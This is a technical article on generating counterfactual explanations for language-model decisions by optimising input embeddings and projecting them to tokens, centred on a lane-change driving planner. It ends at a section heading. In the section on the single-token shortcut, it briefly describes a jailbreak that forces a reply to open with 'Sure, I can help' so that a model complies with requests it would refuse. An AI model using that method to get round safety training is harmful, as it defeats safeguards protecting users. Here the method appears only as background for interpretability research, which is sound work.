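# Counterfactual explanations of language-model decisions by embedding optimisation and token projection

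## Counterfactual explanations, tokens and embeddings

A counterfactual explanation explains a machine-learning model's decision by presenting a minimally changed input that makes the model reach a different, specified decision. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, give the example of a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive or negative. The classifier labels "I loved the movie" positive. Changing "loved" to "hated" makes the label negative, which shows the reader that the label depended on the verb.

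A person can find that swap by inspection, but with a page of figures and a model that has billions of parameters, a program has to do the search. One way is to use embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model substitutes for words before it does anything else with them. The program shifts those numbers a little at a time to make the wanted decision more likely, then turns them back into real words. Fern and Pope (2021) built a version for text classifiers, called CLOSS. Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *DRIV-EX*, built one for language models that plan how a car should move on a highway.

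### The formal problem

The standard formulation of counterfactual explanations comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their usual example is a bank customer who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. They build on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of the "closest possible world". Among all the circumstances in which the customer gets the loan, the explanation should describe those most like the actual ones.

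In symbols, let $x$ be the original input, $f$ the model, $y'$ the decision somebody wants to see, and $d$ a measure of distance between inputs. The counterfactual $x'$ solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'.$$

The decision boundary separates the points in input space that get one decision from those that get another. A counterfactual for a given input is the nearest point on the other side of the boundary.

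The constraint $f(x') = y'$ is awkward for a search, because it either holds or fails and gives no hint of how close a failed attempt came. Wachter and colleagues therefore moved it into the quantity to minimise:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term is a decision loss, which shrinks as the model's output approaches the target. The second penalises distance from the original input. In practice, the method solves for $x'$ at one value of the weight $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again, repeating until the output is close enough to the target.

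Later papers usually put the weight on the cost term instead of the decision loss. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, write the objective as decision loss plus $\lambda$ times cost. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Counterfactual Training*, but also allow penalties other than distance. At any fixed weight the two forms are equivalent, since dividing by $\lambda$ turns one into the other. However, a large $\lambda$ in the 2017 version prioritises flipping the decision, however far the input must move, while in the newer version it prioritises staying close to the original input, even if the decision does not flip.

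The choice of $d$ affects how many features change. Squared Euclidean distance favours small changes spread over every feature. Wachter and colleagues preferred to add up the absolute changes, dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data, because this tends to leave most features unchanged and so makes the explanation easier to understand.

No practical method is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how much computation it takes to find an exact answer. For most kinds of model the problem is NP-hard, so it has no efficient general algorithm unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Under certain assumptions, even finding a change within a fixed factor of the smallest is hard. The gradient methods that most people use can't rule out a smaller counterfactual, so "minimal" in this literature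 nearly always means the smallest change the search found.

### Validity, minimality and plausibility

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the target decision in a fresh run on it. Validity is the easiest property to check, and an invalid counterfactual does not explain the model's decision.

Minimality is how close the counterfactual comes to the smallest change that would flip the decision. One can measure the change by counting the changed features or by adding up the sizes of the changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "minimality" only for the count and "similarity" for the distance, but here "minimality" covers both. The two measures can conflict, since a single large edit may change fewer features than three slight ones but add up to a greater distance.

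Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that a counterfactual that isn't minimal can mislead, because any unnecessary edit can suggest a false cause for the decision. Suppose a rejected loan applicant receives a counterfactual that raises her salary and changes her gender, when raising her salary would have been enough. The counterfactual is valid, but it falsely suggests to her that gender played a part in the decision.

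A counterfactual is plausible if the changed input could occur in reality. In the loan case, Altmeyer and colleagues say that an applicant who follows the advice should end up resembling people who have repaid their loans. Changed text must also be fluent. Plausibility can conflict with minimality, which Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) illustrate in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* with two paths across a decision boundary. The shorter path ends in a region with no training examples, while the longer one stays among realistic cases, and its end point is usually the better explanation.

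Validity and minimality also conflict. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports that language models asked to write their own counterfactuals could not reliably achieve both at once. This is one reason to search for counterfactuals from outside the model.

### Adversarial examples

The same optimisation problem produces adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. Wachter and colleagues call such an alteration "a counterfactual by a different name".

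Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of a handwritten-digit classifier that is always right. This classifier still has counterfactuals. For an image of a 3, one is the most similar image that the classifier labels 9, and that image really is a 9. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because nobody can fool it. The two concepts must therefore differ, and they do so in how they treat the true class. An adversarial example keeps its true class in human eyes while the model changes its answer, so the new answer has to be a mistake.

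Researchers disagree on whether a counterfactual has to change the true class. Freiesleben leaves the question open, as does *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020). *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) holds that a counterfactual should ideally change the human verdict along with the model's, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) makes this a requirement. "I hated the movie" meets all of these definitions. But if replacing "movie" with "film" changed the classifier's prediction, the strict definition would exclude that result as adversarial, although it is probably the most useful thing anyone could learn about the classifier. The looser definition therefore seems better for explaining a model.

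Counterfactual explanations are hard to separate from adversarial examples in text. A few altered pixels rarely turn a picture of a cat into something else, whereas, as *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) points out, a slight edit to a sentence can change its correct label. A search over single-word edits will find some that change the correct label and some that don't, and somebody has to read the results to tell which is which. In driving, there may not even be one agreed correct class. Cardiel and colleagues, for example, work with scenes in which the recorded driver made a manoeuvre that risked a collision and the model chose a safer one.

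### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

A language model works on tokens. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, define the vocabulary as a finite set of tokens. Today these are usually word pieces such as "ing" or "pre", along with common words like "is" and single characters, which let the model spell out any text. Each token has a numeric ID, so a text becomes a sequence of IDs.

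The embedding matrix is a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Given an ID, the model looks up the matching vector, typically adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the results through its layers. At the far end, as *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) sets out, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token:

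$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{\ell_u}},$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $V$ is the vocabulary. The model emits one token on the basis of these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

After the lookup, the model works only with vectors, and it can process any vector of the right length, even one that is not in the table. A soft embedding is a freely adjustable vector that a researcher puts where a token's vector would normally go.

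Soft embeddings are useful because they have gradients. The gradient of a quantity, such as the probability of a particular output token, lists how fast that quantity rises or falls as each number in the input vectors increases. A counterfactual search uses the gradient to adjust the input while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights.

Computing a gradient means working backwards through every layer, which requires the model's weights. Researchers call this white-box access, and Cardiel and colleagues list the need for it among the limitations of their method. Verma and colleagues say an advantage of counterfactual explanations in general is that they require only the ability to run the model and see its answer. The gradient approach gives up this advantage, so an outsider who can only send text to a commercial model cannot use it.

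### The driving task

The task comes from *LC-LLM* by Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024). They took highD, a set of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded over German highways, and described each moment in fixed wording. They then fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model to read the description and write out what one chosen vehicle would do over the next four seconds. The answer includes a digit: 0 for keeping the lane, 1 for a left lane change, or 2 for a right lane change.

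Peng and colleagues meant this as a prediction of what a vehicle on the road will do. Cardiel and colleagues treat the same output as a plan for a vehicle that the model controls. They trained their own versions of three openly available models, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 144,000 scenes. On 24,000 further scenes, each version scored about 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy that penalises both missed and false lane changes. The decisions to be explained therefore come from models that are fairly good at the task.

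Here is a shortened version of a scene that Cardiel and colleagues print, with the items that a counterfactual search may edit.

| Item in the description | Value | Editable |
|---|---|---|
| Lane | left lane of three | no |
| Own velocity (km/h) | forward 104.94, sideways −3.49 | yes |
| Own acceleration | forward 0.43, sideways −0.43 | yes |
| Own type and size | car, 1.92 m wide, 5.36 m long | yes |
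| Own track, last two seconds | six points | no |
| Vehicle at right front | car, 110.41 km/h, 80 m away | yes |
| Vehicle at right rear | car, 101.70 km/h, 20 m away | yes |

Negative sideways values point to the right. For the neighbouring vehicles, the search may change the type, speed, distance and position label (such as "right front"). The recorded answer begins with remarks on the sideways velocity and the free space ahead on the right, followed by the digit 2 and four points of a planned path. A counterfactual explanation would be the smallest change to the editable items that makes the model write 0 instead of 2.

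This rigid template helps the method because a program can check item by item whether an edited scene is still well formed, with "car" or "truck" as the vehicle type and speeds within the range of the training data. Such checks can miss contradictions between items. For example, the last two points of the track are 11.68 metres apart in the direction of travel and 0.4 seconds apart, which gives about 105 km/h and matches the stated velocity. If the search lowers the stated velocity to 95 km/h, the track does not change, and the two no longer agree.

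### Why text is hard to search

Cardiel and colleagues state their problem in the same form as the general one, with tokens in place of features:

$$\arg\min_{x \in V^m} \; c(x^o, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^*_T = \arg\max_{z \in V} P(z \mid y_{<T}, x).$$

Here $x^o$ is the original description of $m$ tokens, and $c$ penalises both distance from the original and lack of fluency. The target token $y^*_T$, here a digit, stands for the wanted decision. The constraint requires it to be the model's most probable choice at step $T$, where the digit appears in the answer, given the text $y_{<T}$ that the model has already written. Because $m$ is fixed, the search can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete any.

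Gradient descent cannot search over $x \in V^m$ directly, because it moves in small steps and tokens are discrete. For example, no token lies a small step from "car" towards "truck". Wachter and colleagues had a simpler version of this problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but their search returned meaningless values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search twice, once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and keeping the result closer to the original input.

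That repair needs one run for every combination of discrete values, and text has far too many combinations. With Llama3, an average scene has 33 editable tokens. If each could become any entry in a vocabulary of 100,000, there would be $10^{165}$ candidate scenes. Cardiel and colleagues considered a much more restricted case, in which each editable token may take at most three values that suit the template, and still found an average of about $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ combinations per scene. At a thousand model runs a second, trying them all would take more than eight years for a single explanation.

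## Choosing the decision and writing the loss

A gradient search avoids trying every combination of tokens, but it needs a single number to reduce, and the planner's answer is several lines of text. In the scene above, the recorded answer has three lines headed "Thought", followed by the digit and the planned path. Whoever runs the search has to choose which part of the answer counts as the decision and write a differentiable loss for it.

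### Finding the token that commits the model

Cardiel and colleagues use one token, the digit, because they regard it as the first token in the template to settle the manoeuvre. They define its position $T$ by its meaning rather than by a token count. The lines of "Thought" vary from scene to scene, so if the digit was the 45th output token for the original scene, the 45th token for an edited scene could be part of a word, and the probability of a "0" there would not be the probability of a manoeuvre. A program can find $T$ by looking for the fixed wording just before it.

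A simpler choice would be the first token of the output. Many multiple-choice tests of language models rank the options by their probability as the first token. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared that ranking with the answers the models wrote. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the top-ranked option differed from the written answer on up to 66.2% of opinion-survey questions and on 51.4% of exam questions. Some answers opened with a pleasantry such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Telling the model to begin with an option letter reduced the mismatch in most cases but did not eliminate it.

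The first token can be a valid answer letter without being the model's choice. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where the opening "A" is only an article. The paper's method starts the model's answer with a phrase such as "The correct option is:", so that the next token has to be the choice. This raised average accuracy for all eight models tested, by between 1.8 and 25.9 percentage points. The driving planner doesn't need the phrase, because it has already been trained to put the digit after fixed words. For a general chatbot, the phrase would give the search a known $T$, but the counterfactual would then explain only what the model answers when it is made to begin that way.

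A token can also have a high probability without committing the model to a decision. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995, but gets about as many answers right when forced to open with its 20th most likely token.

$T$ can also be too late. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, point out that the last few tokens of an answer are largely determined by the text before them. To find where the outcome changes, they generate one answer, go back to each token in it, try the likely alternatives, and let the model finish many times from there. A sudden shift in the mix of final answers marks a "forking token". In one example, GPT-3.5 answers a trivia question, and the correct answer, Robin Tunney, stays the most likely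 outcome until the 34th token. The outcomes then collapse to a wrong name, Mia Sara. A loss on the final name would measure a choice the model had made much earlier.

The driving template has a mild form of this problem. In the answer that Cardiel and colleagues print, the model writes "Potential behavior: Irregular right lane changes" on the line just before the digit's part of the template. Moving $T$ back to the word "right" might bring it closer to the actual choice, but a model could also name a potential behaviour and then decide against it. Resampling from both positions, as Bigelow and colleagues do, would show which matters more. The digit has the practical advantage that a program can read it without interpretation.

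In free text, the target can also have several spellings. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds up the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the versions of each with a leading space, which are all different tokens. A search can use the same sum in its loss. A digit inside quotation marks has only one likely form, so a single target token is enough here.

### The target-token loss

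The DRIV-EX decision loss is the negative logarithm of the target token's probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}(x) = -\log P(y^*_T \mid y_{<T}, x).$$

The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target. It is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Suppose that at step $T$ the model gives "keep lane" a probability of 0.90, "right" 0.08 and "left" 0.02. If the target is "right", the loss is $-\ln 0.08 \approx 2.53$.

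The logits of "keep" and "right" differ by $\ln(0.90/0.08) = 2.42$. We can compute this from the probabilities because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same sum, which cancels in the ratio. To flip the decision to "right", an edit has to close this gap while the logit of "left" stays below that of "right".

The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is the target's probability minus one, and the derivative with respect to any other logit is that token's probability. The loss therefore falls when the target's logit rises or another logit falls. In the example, the derivatives are −0.92 for "right", 0.90 for "keep" and 0.02 for "left". The search passes these derivatives back through the model's layers to the input embeddings. They shrink towards zero as the target becomes more likely, but never reach it, even long after the decision has flipped.

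Validity only requires the target to be the most probable token, so a lower loss does not always mean a valid result. For example, a target at 0.40 ranks first against rivals at 0.35 and 0.25 with a loss of 0.92, while a target at 0.45 ranks below a single rival at 0.55 with a loss of only 0.80. With three options, the target always ranks first if its probability is above one half (a loss below 0.69) and never does if it is below one third (a loss above 1.10). Between those values, the ranking depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two options. DRIV-EX therefore uses the loss to steer the search and checks the ranking separately when it chooses among the candidates.

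### Other ways to score the decision

CLOSS has no $T$ to choose, because it explains binary classifiers that output a single probability. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, minimise the cross-entropy between this output and the target label. For a single target, this is again the negative log of the target's probability, as in the DRIV-EX loss, but with a label in place of a token. With only two labels, a loss below 0.69 always means that the decision has flipped, so the mismatch between loss and validity disappears. The excess push remains, because the loss still favours edits that raise the target's probability from 0.60 to 0.99, even though the classifier has already changed its answer at 0.60.

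Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, object to losses that pull a prediction all the way to 0 or 1, because they encourage larger changes than the flip requires. They use a hinge loss instead:

$$\max(0,\; 1 - z \cdot \text{logit}(f(x'))),$$

where $z$ is 1 if the wanted class is 1, and −1 if it is 0. The penalty falls in a straight line and stops at zero once the logit has reached 1 on the wanted side, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.73. The search then has no reason to make the classifier any surer. *GradCFA* (2026), a more recent method for neural networks, offers both hinge loss and cross-entropy.

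To deal with overshooting, Pope and Fern instead keep the embeddings from every step of the optimisation, 30 by default, and draw candidate words from all of them. The result then depends less on where the optimisation stops.

The loss can also compare the target's score with that of the token the model originally chose. This idea comes from contrastive explanation, which explains why a model produced one output instead of another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give the example of a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient methods attribute this prediction mostly to the word "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig instead take the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for "barking" and "crying". Evidence that supports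 both words equally cancels out, so "dog" stands out.

They use this gradient to find influential words in an unchanged input, whereas a counterfactual search would use it to change the input. The corresponding loss is the original token's logit minus the target's, which is 2.42 in the lane example. Any edit that raises "right" relative to "keep" lowers this loss. But the loss doesn't include "left", so the target can overtake the original token and still lose to the third option. The loss also has no lower limit, so it pushes equally hard however far ahead the target gets.

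Combining the hinge with the logit difference fixes both. Let the loss be

$$\max\!\big(0,\; \kappa + \max_{v \neq y^*_T} \ell_v - \ell_{y^*_T}\big),$$

where $\ell_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $\kappa$ is the lead that the target must reach. This margin loss always compares the target with its strongest rival, and becomes zero when the target is ahead by $\kappa$. Neither CLOSS nor DRIV-EX uses it. The table below compares it, at $\kappa = 0$, with the other two losses for four possible outputs. The target is "right" and the original decision is "keep".

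| Keep / right / left | Target-token loss | Logit difference | Margin loss | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.08 / 0.02 | 2.53 | 2.42 | 2.42 | no |
| 0.35 / 0.40 / 0.25 | 0.92 | −0.13 | 0 | yes |
| 0.55 / 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 1.20 | −1.10 | 0.69 | no |

Only the margin loss is lowest for the valid output. The target-token loss is lowest for the third row, and the logit difference is lowest for the fourth, where the model turns left. In practice one would set $\kappa$ slightly above zero, since a target that leads only slightly may fall behind again after a trivial change.

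Some decisions take more than one token to write. By the chain rule, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The loss is then a sum over the $k$ tokens of the target answer:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P(a_i \mid a_{<i}, y_{<T}, x).$$

According to *Learning Beyond Pattern Matching?* (2024), the usual loss for training a model on questions and answers is the same kind of sum. Here it rewards the exact wording of the answer, including words that don't affect the decision. This does little harm in a short phrase. If "right" has probability 0.08, and "lane" and "change" then have probability 0.99 each, the sum is 2.55, and nearly all of it comes from "right".

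Including the planned path would do much more harm. Forty tokens of coordinates at a probability of 0.5 each would add 27.7 to the loss, and the search would mostly be optimising to reproduce one particular path to the centimetre. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) divides the loss by the number of tokens to compare texts of different lengths, but this would leave the coordinates just as dominant. Minimising the summed loss keeps pushing every token's probability towards 1. A program could safely stop the search once the loss falls to 0.69, because each token must then have a probability above one half, so choosing the most likely token at each step will produce the whole answer.

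### Keeping the input close

Both CLOSS and DRIV-EX add a proximity term to the decision loss. The objective in CLOSS is

$$\min_{E'} \; \text{CE}(M(E'), y') + \sum_{j} |e'_j - e_j|,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, $M$ is the classifier, $e_j$ is the original embedding at position $j$, $e'_j$ is the soft embedding that replaces it, and $E'$ is the whole set of soft embeddings. The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute differences, which favours a few changed positions here just as it favours a few changed features in the loan case. Its pull towards the original is as strong for a tiny change as for a large one, so any change that does too little for the decision shrinks back to nothing.

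DRIV-EX compares directions instead of distances. Its proximity term is

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(x_i, x^o_i),$$

where $x_i$ and $x^o_i$ stand for the embeddings of the current and original tokens at position $i$. The cosine is 1 for an unchanged token and falls as the two vectors point in more different directions, so the term starts at zero. Cardiel and colleagues compute it on real vocabulary tokens, after projection, whereas CLOSS applies its penalty to the soft embeddings.

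Because the cosine term is averaged over positions, it does not inherently favour fewer changes. One replacement with a cosine of 0.4 adds as much to the loss as three with a cosine of 0.8 each. The term also measures similarity between embeddings, which need not reflect how close two numbers are. Changing one token in a speed might alter it by 1 km/h or by 100, and the formula does not guarantee a larger penalty for the larger change.

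As in the general objective, the weight $\lambda$ on the proximity term balances flipping the decision against staying close to the original. Cardiel and colleagues tried values from 0 to 9 and found that 7 worked best.

Even at $\lambda = 7$, the penalty for changing one token is small, because the proximity term is an average over all the tokens. In a scene of 100 tokens, replacing one token with another at a cosine of 0.3 raises the proximity term by 0.007, and so the total loss by 0.049. Raising the target's probability from 0.40 to 0.42 lowers the target-token loss by the same amount. The two changes cancel, so a slightly larger gain in probability would make the search favour the edit, even if 0.40 was already enough for the target to win and the explanation didn't need the edit. A margin loss would not reward that edit, so any positive $\lambda$ would discourage it. DRIV-EX has other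 ways to stay close to the original, which it applies when it turns the optimised embeddings into text.

### Testing the single-token shortcut

Optimising one digit makes sense only if the rest of the plan follows from it. Cardiel and colleagues take this idea from research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. Forcing a model to start its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help" often makes it comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

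The idea was tested on driving by checking whether the path the model wrote after the digit agreed with the digit. In the training data, every right lane change ends more than 0.905 metres to the right of the starting line, every left change ends more than 0.905 metres to the left, and every "keep lane" path ends in between. This threshold is half the difference between the average lane width (3.75 metres) and the average vehicle width (1.94 metres), which is how far a vehicle in the middle of its lane can move sideways before it touches the lane marking.

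| Planner | Agreement on ordinary scenes | Agreement on counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Mistral | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 99.9% | 90.0% |

Cardiel and colleagues conclude that the first key token is enough to steer what follows. The evidence is clear for Llama3, but for the other two models, disagreement between the digit and the path rose from almost zero to 8.2% and 10.0%. In those cases the counterfactual changed the digit, which labels the manoeuvre, without changing the path to match, and a vehicle would follow the path.

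The percentages may also slightly overstate how well the shortcut works. They match 45 of 49 scenes for Mistral and 81 of 90 for Qwen2.5, which are the full test sets. But the decision flipped in only 41 and 53 of those scenes, and no whole number of scenes out of 41 or 53 gives the published percentages. The test therefore seems to include scenes in which the digit never changed. If all the disagreements came from flipped scenes, agreement after a flip would be about 90% for Mistral and 83% for Qwen2.5.

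The disagreements may have arisen because optimising for the digit alone changed it without changing the path to match, or because the edited scenes were odd enough to make the model less coherent in general. Running the same check on equally odd but unoptimised scenes would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the model reasons before it decides

The consistency test covers the text after the digit, but the text before it can also cause problems. The loss depends on $y_{<T}$, which includes the "Thought" lines that describe the scene. In the printed example, these lines begin with the sideways velocity, −3.49. If the search changes that velocity to 0 in the input but keeps the old answer up to $T$, the model reads a scene with no sideways motion, followed by notes in its own answer that give a sideways velocity of −3.49 and suggest a right lane change.

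A loss computed on this mixture can be wrong in both directions. The edit may appear to fail because the old notes still support a lane change, although on a fresh run the model would write new notes and keep its lane. Or the digit may flip under the old notes but flip back when the model writes new ones. Cardiel and colleagues' validity condition also includes $y_{<T}$, so it matches a fresh run only if the model has rewritten that text for the edited scene.

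Rewriting the notes after every edit would remove the contradiction, but the model would have to generate them token by token each time. The gradient would also be incomplete, because the scene affects the digit both directly and through the notes. The notes are discrete tokens, so ordinary backpropagation treats them as fixed and computes only the direct effect.

Work on longer chains of reasoning suggests that this can matter a great deal. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step in several families of models. The models typically jumped from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. In 33.8% of them, the wrong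 option was ahead by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead. If $T$ lies after such a point, the old reasoning may largely fix the answer, even if the input is edited.

The decision may even come before the reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models deciding whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the models' internal activations with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. When altering the activations changed the decision, the reasoning often justified the new choice. If so, the old notes are a by-product of the old decision, and keeping them gives the model arguments for the choice that the search is meant to overturn. The planner's three formulaic lines may have less influence than pages of free reasoning, but reusing them is a mistake whether the reasoning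 comes before the decision or after it.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason for generating the text again, arguing that one chain of thought is too little evidence about what causes a model's decision because the model could have written many others. In the paper's decision-making tasks, artificial edits to the reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with resampling it. Notes carried over from another scene are also text that the model might never have written for this one.

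The final check should therefore discard the old answer. The model gets only the edited scene and writes its whole output again. A program then finds the new $T$, compares the digit with the target and tests whether the path agrees. One run is enough if the model always picks its most probable token. If it samples, a target with a probability of 0.40 at $T$ will appear in about 40% of runs that reach $T$ with the same notes, and different notes will change that percentage. The check then needs many runs, and its result is the share that give the target decision.

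## Searching with gradients and projecting to tokens

The loss scores every scene, and its gradient shows which small changes to the input embeddings would lower that score. But following the gradient produces soft embeddings, which are vectors that match no token. Since a counterfactual has to consist of tokens, the search needs a rule for moving between soft embeddings and real tokens.

### The core loop

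The rule in DRIV-EX comes from PEZ, an algorithm that Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023). They designed it to write prompts, such as eight tokens that make an image generator produce a picture similar to a given one. PEZ starts from random tokens, whereas Cardiel and colleagues start from the scene they want to explain.

The search keeps one soft embedding $e_i$ for each position in the input. At the start, each soft embedding equals the vector of the original token. Every round then has four steps:

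1. Project each soft embedding to the token whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it:
$$x_i = \arg\max_{v \in E} \frac{e_i \cdot v}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$
where $E$ is the embedding matrix.
2. Run the model on the projected tokens and compute the loss, which is the target-token loss plus the weighted proximity term.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors of the projected tokens.
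4. Apply that gradient to the soft embeddings.

The next round projects the soft embeddings from their new positions. DRIV-EX runs 15 rounds. In each one, a fluency model also uses the soft embeddings to generate a readable candidate scene.

Step 4 is the straight-through update. Ordinary calculus would pass the gradient back through the projection, but a slight movement of a soft embedding almost never changes which token is nearest. The derivative of the projection is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the gradient would vanish. The straight-through update ignores the projection and treats the gradient at the token as if it were the gradient at the soft embedding:

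$$e \leftarrow e - \eta \, \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x), \qquad x = \text{Proj}_E(e),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. If the loss would fall when the token's vector moves in some direction, the soft embedding moves that way too, and may eventually come closer to a different token.

This is a heuristic, because the gradient at "car" describes tiny movements away from "car", while the next token may be far away. Bäuerle and Wexler show in *What does BERT dream of?* that even neighbouring tokens can have very different effects. They searched for text that strongly activates individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. In one sentence, the word "for" strongly activated a neuron, but none of its displayed neighbours in embedding space was among the thirty most activating words.

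The formula above is plain gradient descent. DRIV-EX instead uses Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. While the gradient for a number in the embedding stays constant, Adam moves that number by about $\eta$ per step, whatever the gradient's size.

The straight-through update also affects the proximity term. DRIV-EX computes this term on the projected tokens, so it stays at its minimum, with zero gradient, until a token changes. The term therefore lets the soft embeddings drift away from the original, and starts to pull back only once one of them projects to a new token.

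### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens: car (1, 0), van (0.8, 0.6) and truck (0, 1). The original token is "car". The gradient is (0.2, −0.8) at every step and the step size is 0.25, so plain gradient descent adds (−0.05, 0.2) to the soft vector each time.

| Step | Soft vector | Cosine with car | Cosine with van | Cosine with truck | Projects to |
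|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.0) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | car |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.2) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.21 | car |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.4) | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.41 | van |
| 4 | (0.80, 0.8) | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.71 | van |
| 6 | (0.70, 1.2) | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.86 | van |
| 7 | (0.65, 1.4) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.91 | truck |

After the first step, the soft vector has moved but still projects to "car", so the model's input is unchanged. The second step continues from the moved vector and reaches "van". Reaching "truck" takes five more steps.

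Now suppose the search resets the soft vector to the nearest token after every step. The first step again leads to (0.95, 0.2), the nearest token is again "car", and the reset returns the vector to (1, 0). Every later step repeats the first, so the search never leaves "car", even though every gradient points towards "truck".

The constant gradient is accurate here while the projected tokens stay the same, because the model receives the same input and returns the same gradient. Repeating a search that resets therefore gives no new information. The simplification is using the same gradient after the token has changed to "van".

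### Why PEZ keeps the continuous vector

With resets, a single step has to be long enough to reach the next token. In the example, the step size must exceed about 0.385 to get from "car" to "van", and 0.833 to get from "van" to "truck". A search with a step size of 0.4 would reach "van" and stay there. Without resets, the search eventually reaches "truck" with any positive step size, because small movements add up.

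This matches what Wen and colleagues found when they compared PEZ with two earlier methods that project after every update and continue from the projected token. Those searches stagnate when the nearest tokens are far away and the learning rate is poorly chosen, and the rates that worked depended heavily on the model. They used learning rates of 1, 3 and 10 for the earlier methods and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ.

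The remedy comes from research on quantised neural networks, whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Rounding the weights after every training step loses small updates in the same way. Later methods therefore keep a continuous copy of the weights, add the updates to the copy, and round only when they run the network.

PEZ improved accuracy only modestly. When Wen and colleagues optimised ten-token prompts for sorting news articles into four topics, PEZ reached 77.1% accuracy and the simplest method with resets reached 74.4%. On two sentiment tasks, the methods were within a percentage point of each other. A well-tuned search with resets can evidently do nearly as well as PEZ, so part of PEZ's advantage is that it needs less tuning.

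Another way out of the trap is to project at every step but ban each token already tried, as the existing algorithm SIPIT does. In the toy example, it would try "car", rule it out and try another token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, compared SIPIT with their own method for reconstructing a text from the vectors in the last layer of GPT-2, a small language model. SIPIT recovered all 100 test texts exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token.

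Banning tokens works there because each position in the text has its own target vector, so the algorithm can test one token at a time. In a driving scene, the digit depends on all the editable tokens together. "Van" might fail with the original speed but succeed with a lower one, so a search that had banned "van" would miss that combination.

### Projecting once at the end

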